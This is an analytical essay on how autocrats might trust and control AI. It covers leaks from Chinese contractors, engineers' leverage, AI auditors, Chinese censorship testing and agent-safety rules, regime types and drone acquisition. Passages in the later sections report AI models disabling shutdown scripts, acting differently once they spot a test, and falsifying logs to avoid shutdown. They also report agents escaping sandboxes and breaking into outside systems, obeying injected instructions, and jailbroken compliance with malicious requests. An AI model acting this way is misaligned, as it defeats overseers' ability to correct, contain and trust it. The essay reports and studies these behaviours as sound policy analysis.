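Rulers have some reason to worry about leaks. On 16 February 2024, somebody uploaded internal files from i-Soon to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Shanghai company hacked foreign targets for Chinese state agencies. Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with high confidence that the files were genuine. The leak contained more than 500 documents, including candid chats between employees, according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024). Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the Chinese police were investigating how the files got out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

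Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, an analyst at Equinix thought a vengeful former employee was the most likely source, but he also listed a rival contractor and a foreign intelligence agency as possibilities.

The leak from Geedge Networks was much bigger. Geedge sells internet censorship systems, and its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a related state laboratory appeared online. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes source code, work logs and internal messages, although a single software archive accounts for about 500 gigabytes. Reporters and researchers had already spent almost a year studying 100,000 Geedge documents that leaked in 2024, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall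 to autocratic regimes* (2025). This leaker is also unknown. Bill Xia, who runs a company that makes software for evading the firewall, told The Epoch Times that the leak was deliberate and probably internal, but he based this on its size and a recent rise in such disclosures, neither of which identifies the leaker.

GoLaxy is the closest of the three to an AI developer. Its documents describe a system that uses AI to profile people on social media and write propaganda aimed at them. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of these documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents appear to come from an employee who was upset about wages and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). GoLaxy called the newspaper's information "misinformation"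 and denied having ties to any government agency, but after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.

So no one has proved that an insider was responsible for any of these leaks, though it seems likely in GoLaxy's case. The best guesses about motive involve resentment at an employer more than opposition to the Communist Party. All three companies were contractors, and none of the leaks is known to have exposed a system that Xi Jinping personally relies on.

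GoLaxy's size also suggests that a 2 percent risk of leaking per person is far too high for ordinary staff. The company employed nearly 1,000 people, so a 2 percent risk would have made a leak practically certain. If the chance of a leak from 1,000 people was one in two, each person's risk was about 0.07 percent. With that risk, a group of 50 would leak only about 3 percent of the time, and a ruler who thought a leak and an undetected fault equally harmful should admit about 85 people, not 30. The real risk may be even lower, since we know about GoLaxy only because it leaked. But it could be higher for people who understand the palace's AI, because a foreign spy would try much harder to recruit one of them than to recruit someone who wrote GoLaxy's sales brochures.

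Having fewer insiders would not prevent every leak. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic exposed internal documents in March 2026 by leaving them in an unsecured data store. A smaller staff might be slower to notice such a mistake.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

China has been restricting its AI specialists' travel in ways that suggest fear of leaks. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States over concerns about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* adds that officials were choosing whom to restrict by their importance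 to the country, not just by rank or employer. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

The reports from May and September rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and the ministry responsible did not comment on either. But one restriction is public. A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the government stop citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. These travel bans have no stated limit in the translation published by Sinocism, while bans for the other offences in the same article last between six months and three years. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China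 uses the rule only once there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These measures restrict engineers' travel without limiting what they know, and rivalry with the United States is enough to explain them, even if Chinese leaders don't fear a coup. The measures could still reduce the number of people who understand Chinese AI, because ambitious engineers may move abroad before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

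China's AI companies also provide the strongest evidence against a general move toward secrecy. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and test the models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this openness has won the companies trust and users around the world. In October 2026 the government proposed restricting exports of the country's most advanced models, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source technology would be exempt. But a surveillance system built on a published model would still contain secret data and changes, and most of its faults might be in those secret parts.

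### How engineers gain leverage

If only five people understand the ruler's system, losing any of them would be a serious problem. Suppose the system has five compartments with one engineer in each, and each engineer has a 10 percent chance every year of dying, fleeing or being arrested. The chance that at least one compartment will lose its only expert within a year is 41 percent. With two engineers in each compartment, the chance that one will lose both is only 5 percent, but the ruler then has ten people who might leak secrets.

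An irreplaceable engineer can demand a great deal. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's main network, which only he knew. He kept refusing after the police arrested him, and gave up the passwords only when the mayor visited him in jail. The network kept running, but for days nobody else could administer it. His leverage was temporary, and he later went to prison.

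Most engineers would not need to be so blunt. An engineer who wants more money can say that a six-day repair will take six months, and the ruler has nobody else to ask. Engineers can also get rid of a rival by making the system flag that person. The ruler may end up overpaying all of them, as dictators do in Wintrobe's account.

He can also use force. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work in a prison design bureau, where he developed a successful bomber. Other engineers could check the bomber's design, and pilots could test it in the air, but it is harder to tell whether an imprisoned engineer has hidden something in an AI system, such as a secret loyalty to someone else.

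A ruler may still fear an engineer less than a general. The engineer has no troops and probably could not govern if he seized power, so he would have to sell his help to somebody who could. That advantage disappears if the machines he maintains are armed. Anyone who can change the software of an automated palace guard can take command of it, so the ruler faces the guardianship dilemma again.

### AI that audits AI

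The ruler might also try to avoid relying on engineers by using AI to maintain and check his other AI systems. Developers are already moving this way, though for speed rather than out of distrust. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity each week, and people review about 50 of them, which is around one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. People at frontier AI companies still set the main research directions and make the most important decisions about releasing models.

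An AI auditor could outperform a tiny human team. Suppose the auditor shares one in five of the system's faults and therefore never finds them, but finds 90 percent of the rest. It would catch 72 percent of all faults, compared with 23 percent for five engineers in the original model. A ruler who has already dismissed most of his engineers has good reason to use it.

However, running it again cannot bring the total above 80 percent. The faults it misses may also be the worst ones, since a model that has learned to favour the wrong side may approve of another model that does the same. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents pass their misalignment on to more capable successors. They report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An auditor from a different developer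 might share fewer faults with the system, but then the ruler has to trust that developer's engineers.

If he removes the last engineers, he loses anyone who could tell him that the auditor is wrong. He can ask the auditor to explain itself in plain language, but he cannot check the explanation, and a sycophantic system may give him the one he hopes to hear. After several years without engineers, he may not be able to reverse his decision, because nobody will know the system well enough to take over.

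Somebody also has to install the auditor and tell it what to look for. Forethought wants AI projects to be secure even against their own senior executives, who might otherwise plant secret loyalties. In an autocracy, whoever runs the auditor could do the same. The existing engineers may also sabotage the auditor before it replaces them. People will still have to replace broken chips and keep the power on, though they could do that without understanding the model.

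### Secret programmes that checked their own work

Secret projects can still have strong checks. Before the first atomic test, some physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and others calculated that it would not. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed one another's work, although the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, preferred strict limits on sharing information. This openness also exposed secrets to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

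In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the AI Futures Project doubts that a secret AI project would do as well. It predicts that only a few dozen people would check whether the most advanced systems were trustworthy, and that the White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each "is a leak risk". The prediction is about American companies and an elected president, so fear of leaks can reduce the number of people checking in a democracy too.

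Autocracies can also organise serious internal review. In 1955 the Soviet Union opened a second secret nuclear weapons laboratory in the Urals, partly to compete with the first. Two groups of experts could then judge each other's designs without revealing them to outsiders. But reviewing a palace security system is riskier for the ruler, because an engineer who finds a weakness might be able to use it against him the same day. A Soviet weapons designer could not easily have used a warhead to remove the country's leader.

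A rival who obtained a copy of the AI system could test plots against it until he found one it did not detect. Even a ruler with no unusual fear of his staff would therefore keep the weights away from most of them.

The autocrat could still let more staff test the system, though. If only five engineers have full access, as in the original model, the chance of a leak is 10 percent and the chance that someone spots the fault is 23 percent. Suppose another 45 people can only put questions to the system, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking something serious and a 3 percent chance of spotting the fault. Adding them raises the chance of a leak to 17 percent and the chance of detection to 80 percent.

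A very suspicious ruler might not even let testers ask the system questions, because they could ask which generals the palace suspects. He could have them test it on files about invented generals, but they would then miss any fault that appears only with the real files.

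## How autocratic governments control AI they do not trust

A ruler who keeps his engineers away from the palace's AI system may still distrust the system itself. The argument's fifth premise is that this distrust is too weak to cancel his preference for machines over people. Outsiders don't know how likely Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin think it is that a machine would betray them, but their governments' published AI rules give some idea of what officials fear.

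Most of these rules concern content, such as what a chatbot tells citizens about the Tiananmen massacre. Controlling an AI system's actions is a different problem. If a system at army headquarters ordered an armoured battalion to the palace, a censor checking for banned words or criticism of the ruler would let the order through.

### China's tests for chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the basic rules for the country's chatbots. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the authorities. If illegal content appears, the company must stop it, correct the model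 and report the problem.

Regulators softened these rules before they took effect. According to The Decoder, an April 2023 draft would have required a government safety review of every model. Under the final version, only services offered to the public need a review, and companies are expected to take effective measures rather than to succeed every time.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation describes how to test a model in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Testing starts with the training data. If more than 5 percent of a sample from a website or other source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. Assessors then check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also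 checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be acceptable.

The company also builds a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The questions cover 31 risks. Before any filtering, at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. The model should refuse every question in the first bank and none in the second. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, assessors put 300 questions from the first bank to the model, which must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The second bank, which must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, stops companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

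Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, and regulators give it a broad meaning. CSET points out in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of a draft standard on training data, that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Of the 31 risks in the chatbot standard, eight are mainly political, nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern business conduct, personal rights and accuracy. The list does not include the risk that a system will act without permission, although the standard includes instructions for companies to inspect their models for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs.

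The newest of these rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI companions. They apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tutoring bots and office assistants, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures", such as offering help and contacting a guardian. The rules address a chatbot's emotional influence on its users, which keyword lists cannot measure very well, but the rules still concern what the chatbot writes.

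All these rules protect the party from what companies might publish and citizens might read, so they are poor evidence about whether Xi would trust an AI to guard him. The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a system that Xi's office built for its own use.

### Russia and Vietnam

Russia's main official document on AI is a national strategy that Putin approved by decree in October 2019 and revised in February 2024. Its principles include security, which covers reducing the risk of harm from AI, and transparency, which means people should be able to explain how a system reached its result. Companies that test technologies such as driverless vehicles under relaxed rules have more specific duties. Since a 2024 amendment, they have had to insure themselves against harm their AI causes.

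Much of the pressure on Russian chatbots comes from laws that were not written for AI. Since March 2022, people who spread "false information" about the armed forces have risked up to 15 years in prison. This gives developers a clear reason to make their chatbots avoid the war in Ukraine, even without a bank of test questions. Putin has also complained about content, saying that Western models are biased against Russian culture.

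Vietnam, a one-party state, passed a general law on AI in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law requires that people keep control over AI systems and be able to intervene in their decisions and behaviour, so on paper it covers actions as well as words. But it exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography, which is where a ruler who feared his subordinates would most want to use AI. The public law therefore reveals little about how Vietnam's leaders would control AI in the security services. The exemption does not show that they are hiding anything, since the European Union's AI Act has a similar one.

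Sania and colleagues compared systems including Russia's Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro, and a Chinese police platform in Xinjiang that flags people as suspicious. They found that in both democracies and autocracies, centralised systems under executive control often operate without formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions.

### How much Chinese models censor

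Content control works fairly well. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. They also censored more than the foreign models when the questions were in English, which suggests that censored Chinese training data is not the whole explanation.

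The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. In January 2025 the software company Promptfoo assembled 1,360 prompts on topics that are sensitive in China, and DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85 percent of them. Promptfoo was looking for the limits of what R1 would discuss, so a higher rate than Pan and Xu's is unsurprising. Promptfoo also found that rephrasing the questions easily got around the censorship.

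Chinese and Russian developers seem to censor their models mainly for their own citizens. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries by asking about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Some models refused to answer, and some left out or played down important facts. Models from all these places showed some censorship, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

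Other people with a copy of the model can remove much of this censorship. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. Within a month, the American company Perplexity published a retrained version, R1 1776, after its experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues examined a smaller model from the same family. Perplexity's version answered freely, but the refusals returned when they tested a copy compressed by storing the weights as less precise numbers, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run.

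Both results should worry an autocrat. If Perplexity can train the party line out of a model in a month, a disloyal engineer with access to the regime's system might be able to train out its loyalty. The compressed copy suggests that engineers who think they have corrected a fault may bring it back with an ordinary technical change.

### Can a chatbot learn doublespeak?

Harari expected content control to be harder than this, because a chatbot might take the Russian constitution's promise of free speech literally. It could compare that promise with what happens to dissidents and criticise the government for betraying a core Russian value. In *Nexus* he asks how engineers could explain to the chatbot that it should not believe the constitution or mention that nobody else does.

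China is a harder test of this idea than Russia because its official core socialist values include democracy, freedom and the rule of law. A Chinese chatbot has to uphold freedom while refusing to discuss people imprisoned for exercising it. The two banks of refusal questions test roughly this skill, since a model must answer questions about China's political system without saying anything politically unacceptable.

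The measurements suggest that developers mostly avoid Harari's problem rather than solve it. A chatbot can refuse a question without understanding why it is sensitive. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model often skipped its usual reasoning on forbidden topics and went straight to a stock reply, as if it had memorised the answer. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app also saw it start to answer questions about Tiananmen, then delete the text and suggest another subject. Apparently a separate filter was removing answers that the model itself had not learned to withhold.

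Changing the subject is clumsier than human doublespeak, but it is good enough for most censorship. A skilled official can talk about freedom for an hour without giving anyone a reason to ask about dissidents, while a user can tell that there is something to hide when a chatbot suddenly changes the subject. Models can also repeat the official line when they do answer. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it tested.

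So Harari was too pessimistic about what censors can do, at least with chatbots that talk to the public. His point is stronger for systems that have to act, because a system that tells the police whom to arrest can't avoid a sensitive question the way a chatbot can. If its instructions include both the constitution and the ruler's wishes, it needs a rule for which to follow when they conflict, and a government that never admits to the conflict will find it awkward to write that rule down.

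The ruler also has to decide how heavily to censor his own AI adviser. He needs to ask it about coups, corrupt relatives and who might succeed him, subjects that public chatbots are trained to avoid. He would probably want a version without those limits. In that case, he could learn very little about it from the public model's test results.

### Why good answers do not prove good behaviour

CAISI's evaluation also shows that a model that has learned which political topics to avoid can still obey malicious instructions. CAISI tested whether AI agents would follow instructions hidden by an attacker in the material they were working with. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents running on American frontier models. When testers used a common technique to get around its safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious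 requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. DeepSeek may have spent less on security than its richer rivals. Whatever the reason for the model's weakness, the comparison shows that a company can satisfy the censors and still produce an agent that follows instructions from outsiders.

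Controlling what a model says does not necessarily control what it does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although OpenAI's developers had worked hard on what their models say. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* carries a Reuters report that, at about the same time, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot also offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, so it has to comply with China's content rules, which were not designed to prevent an escape.

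Training a model to avoid certain topics might also make its work worse. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws about 19 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had intended this. It suggested that the model had learned to associate words like "Tibet" with something bad, and that this association made its code worse. That explanation is a guess, but the result means that a test of a model's political answers would not detect a change in the quality of its work.

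A pass rate is the wrong measure for actions that could do great harm even once. It suits a chatbot because each bad answer does limited harm. A palace system might help the ruler's rival in one situation in 10,000 and behave perfectly in the rest. A test of 1,000 random situations would have about a 90 percent chance of missing this fault. If the test did find it once, the system would still score 99.9 percent, far above any threshold in the Chinese standard.

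Content is also easier to judge than actions. An assessor can read an answer and decide whether it breaks a rule, but the same action may be right in one situation and disastrous in another. Deleting a file, for example, is normal work for an agent with permission to do it, so the assessor has to know who gave the order and what the agent was supposed to be doing.

Some methods of censorship can also be used to control AI agents. An agent acts by issuing commands, and software can block forbidden commands just as it blocks forbidden words. A government that already registers models and inspects companies has the legal power to withdraw dangerous products and officials who could learn to check agents. China already has such a system, which gives it a head start over countries that have to build one from nothing.

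### China's rules on loss of control

Chinese officials distinguish between the two problems, at least in writing. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, has published three versions of a national framework on AI safety. According to The Standard, the committee warned in the 2024 version that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, it added that AI's intelligence might leap unexpectedly, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in that version, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on keeping AI under human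 control a "major leap".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, turns from the distant future to recent events. It warns that models may seize system privileges without permission, deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse users' instructions. Its examples include models that disabled a script meant to shut them down and models that behaved differently once they recognised a test. Another example, of models that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores, closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety evaluations less valid.

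An appendix covers AI agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. A person should approve its high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and shut down any processes it left running. The commentary compares this to managing personnel from hiring to retirement. A ruler who has spent years limiting what any one general can do would find the approach familiar.

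The framework is guidance, not law, but a policy that three government bodies issued in May 2026 is closer to a set of duties. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contrasts this policy with earlier rules, which focused on content, registration and data. In an official question-and-answer session that Sinocism translated, the cyberspace regulator named "unauthorized actions" and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* adds that agents in fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration and product recalls. By September, China had also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

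Chinese researchers are studying the problem too. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, according to aisafetychina. The researchers identified two main triggers. One was self-preservation, as when an agent that expected to be shut down falsified its logs. The other was loyalty to a particular person or group, which led agents to bend the rules for that party's benefit at the expense of everyone else's safety. Such loyalty might appeal to a ruler if it were directed at him, but an agent at the interior ministry could be loyal to the minister instead.

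### Caution or false confidence

These rules and studies could mean that autocrats are wary of AI and will delegate to it slowly. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while regulators finished their rules. The PLA's newspaper still insists that human commanders make the final decision. After American researchers gave stark warnings about AI in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop it from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

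But the 2023 delay was short and concerned content. There is no similar sign that fear of what agents might do has slowed their spread. Beijing wants smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate of 70 percent by 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026), and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to a State Council plan that CSET translated. TC260's framework calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" in the same paragraph that sets out its safety aims. The adoption targets are for the economy, and a government that promotes agents there may still refuse to let one command a military division. But they show that officials can worry about losing control of AI and still delegate to it rapidly.

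The other possibility is that success at controlling content makes rulers overconfident. In the simple model of the ruler's choice, a ruler who thinks a general and a machine are each 5 percent likely to betray him will not accept any extra damage from the machine's errors. Suppose his regulators then tell him the machine has passed every political test, and he lowers his estimate for it to 2 percent. He will now accept up to 3 extra units of damage. If the tests measured only the content of the machine's answers, its real chance of betraying him is still 5 percent, and he has accepted the extra damage without reducing his risk of betrayal.

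Harari has said that the only thing missing for an algorithm to take over an authoritarian regime is enough trust from the people at the top. A chatbot that never embarrasses the ruler could help create that trust. The ruler may mistake its lack of criticism for loyalty, as Wintrobe's dictator does with his subjects.

No one has documented a ruler who reasoned this way, and the experts at TC260 clearly do not, since they warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. But a ruler is less likely to read a technical framework than a short report from an official who wants to give him good news. That official can already quote precise pass rates for what a model says, but has no comparable figures for what it does.

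China's mandatory standard for agents should therefore be more informative than another framework. The case for caution will be stronger if developers must prove that they can stop an agent that resists, and that it stays within its permissions when it does not detect a test. If they can pass mainly by showing that their agents give acceptable answers, the standard will give the ruler another reassuring score without showing that the agents can be controlled. It also matters whether the police and the army have to follow the standard.

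## Personalist, party-based and military regimes compared

Autocracies differ in who can overrule the ruler, how rulers fall and what happens to them afterwards. These differences should affect how much authority rulers hand to AI. In China, party bodies, ministries and the army would all have a say in whether soldiers and police must follow a safety standard for AI agents. In Eritrea, President Isaias Afwerki could probably decide this alone.

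### Who controls policy, appointments and the police

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classify the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They ask who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A ruling party controls them in a dominant-party regime, the officer corps in a military regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and one man and the people around him in a personalist regime. Many regimes are hybrids of the party, military and personalist types. One of two rarer types is indirect military rule, where elected politicians hold office but officers ban popular parties or dictate important policies.

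A regime led by a military officer is not necessarily a military regime. Idi Amin was a general when he seized power in Uganda in 1971, but he kept most of the army out of his decisions, so Geddes and colleagues class his regime as personalist. They distinguish a strongman from the head of a junta using facts such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the ruler has had other officers jailed or killed.

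A country's regime type can also change quickly. Military men governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but the data divide that period into three regimes. General René Barrientos ruled in alliance with civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders followed in 1969, and Colonel Hugo Banzer established personal rule in 1971.

### How each type falls, and what happens to its leaders

Force ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell, and more than 60 percent of the dominant-party ones. Force here includes uprisings, insurgencies and foreign invasions as well as coups, so these figures do not measure betrayal by insiders. Military regimes more often ended without force, through elections or rule changes that the officers accepted.

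After losing power, 69 percent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent of dominant-party leaders. Monarchs and military rulers fell in between. When a democracy replaced the regime, 80 percent of party leaders avoided all three, but only 36 percent of personalist rulers did. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is because a personalist regime leaves behind no strong party or professional army to protect its former leader or enforce a promise of immunity. A personalist ruler therefore has little reason to negotiate his departure.

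Military rulers, however, lose office most often. Between 16 and 20 percent of them lost it each year, depending on the data, compared with about 5 percent of monarchs. At 18 percent a year, a junta leader has a 63 percent chance of losing power within five years, while a monarch's chance is 23 percent. The junta often outlasts its leader because fellow officers replace him.

A personalist ruler does not necessarily have the most to fear from insiders. In the simple model of the ruler's choice, he has a high loss from a betrayal (L), while a junta leader faces a high chance of betrayal by subordinates (p_h). Suppose both think a machine has a 1 percent chance of betraying them. A personalist ruler with L at 100 units and p_h at 5 percent will accept up to 4 extra units of damage from the machine's errors. A junta leader with L at 50 units and p_h at 8 percent will accept up to 3.5. This difference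 is small, so how much they delegate may depend more on what AI they can obtain and who can stop them.

### What each type of ruler would want

Almost nobody inside a personalist regime can veto the ruler's purchase of an AI system or insist that independent engineers inspect it. But the ruler has difficulty getting a system that works, because skilled organisations take years to build and need some protection from arbitrary dismissals and from relatives who want jobs. If he has weakened the army and the civil service to protect himself, he may have nobody competent to build an AI system that would protect him better.

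A ruling party is more likely to have research institutes, trained officials and a police force that keeps decent records. Its leaders can also divide control of an AI system, for instance by letting the police hold the data while the party's discipline inspectors see the results. They have good reason to, because whoever ran a system that read every official's messages could use it against the others. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about the police after Stalin died in March 1953 and Lavrenty Beria took charge of them, and it was partly why they had arrested him by late June. A party's leaders might block a system that would protect them all from plots, because each fears that another would take control of it.

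Military rulers have a more personal reason to object to AI, because software that commands a division replaces a general, and generals run the government. But they need not object to machines that replace privates and conscripts, and they may welcome machines that replace ambitious captains. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and lost it eight months later to Captain Ibrahim Traoré. Generals who want to avoid a similar coup could put armed drones under the high command instead of giving more troops to junior officers. Unlike a personalist ruler, they also have the option of handing over power and returning to barracks with their careers intact.

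A monarch can give the most sensitive systems to his relatives, who hold their positions only while the monarchy lasts. They may still want a different king, but ruling families rarely arrest or kill the monarchs they replace, so he has less to gain from AI that protects him from them.

The table sets out these expectations. The last column is a prediction from incentives, not a finding.

| Type | Fear of insiders | Ability to build or buy AI | Who could veto delegation | Who would control the system | Expected delegation (prediction) |
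|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | High, mainly because a fall is so dangerous | Often weak at building; can buy with money and a willing supplier | Almost nobody inside the regime | The ruler, a relative or palace staff | High, with weak checks, wherever a system works |
| Party-based | Moderate | Often strong | Other party leaders, the police and the army | Several organs, unless one leader captures it | Wide in administration, slower in command of armed force |
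| Military | High, because leaders fall often | Varies; usually buys | Fellow officers | The high command or separate services | Machines replace soldiers, but seldom officers |
| Monarchy | Low | Strong in the Gulf, weaker elsewhere | Senior relatives | The ruling family | Wide, with relatives in charge |

### Why Xi's China is hard to place

Most political scientists have classed the People's Republic of China as a party-based regime, and a party of about 100 million members still runs it. But by some of the tests Geddes and colleagues use, Xi looks more like a personalist ruler. He has purged almost the whole Central Military Commission, and in 2018 he had the limit on presidential terms removed. The data of Geddes and colleagues end in 2010, so they don't cover his rule, which began in 2012.

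The Central Committee still meets to confirm expulsions, and a party congress is due to choose new leaders in 2027. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these bodies can restrain Xi or only approve what he has already decided.

A single label fits such a case poorly. For their later book, *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz added traits that vary over time and a measure of personalism, according to the project's page, *Autocratic Regime Data Set*. With a measure like that, researchers can assess how personalist the Chinese regime has become instead of assigning it to one category.

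The prediction for China depends on whether Xi has escaped the party's vetoes. If he has, he combines a personalist ruler's freedom with a party state's engineers, so he should be able to delegate more to AI than a purely personalist or purely party-based regime could. If the party can still restrain him, its other leaders will probably want a share of control over any system that watches them.

### Who acquired armed drones

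Several studies have examined which governments acquire drones. A drone with a human pilot is far from an autonomous weapon, but it lets a ruler depend on fewer people, as Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) point out in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*. They quote Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, who predicted in 2015 that authoritarian regimes that distrust people would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

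Autocracies did not lead the way in acquiring drones, which suggests that distrust of subordinates was not the main reason for acquiring them. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) found that 24 of the 34 countries that held medium or heavy drones, armed or unarmed, were democracies. They acknowledge that this is partly because most rich countries are democracies, but argue that democracies also have their own reasons to want drones. Elected leaders have to justify military spending and lose public support when soldiers die in wars that seem unnecessary, and their voters tend to value individual lives and the laws of war. An elected leader may therefore want drones to avoid losing soldiers, whereas a distrustful autocrat wants them because soldiers can refuse orders.

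*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, and suggested that each had its own incentives. This supports Work's prediction less strongly than the 2016 article implies by saying that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. Countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were also more likely to want drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

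Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, but 18 more countries had obtained them by 2019, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the same researchers found that regime type had no significant effect on whether countries pursued or obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2010, but that non-democracies then became significantly more likely to do both. They attribute the change to China, which had begun to export armed drones and made them much easier for non-democracies to get.

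This explanation does not depend on autocrats having become more afraid of their officers around 2011. Some may have wanted armed drones for years but had no seller, while others may have become interested only when a cheap product appeared. In either case, observers can infer little about a ruler's purchases from his fear unless they also know what he could buy.

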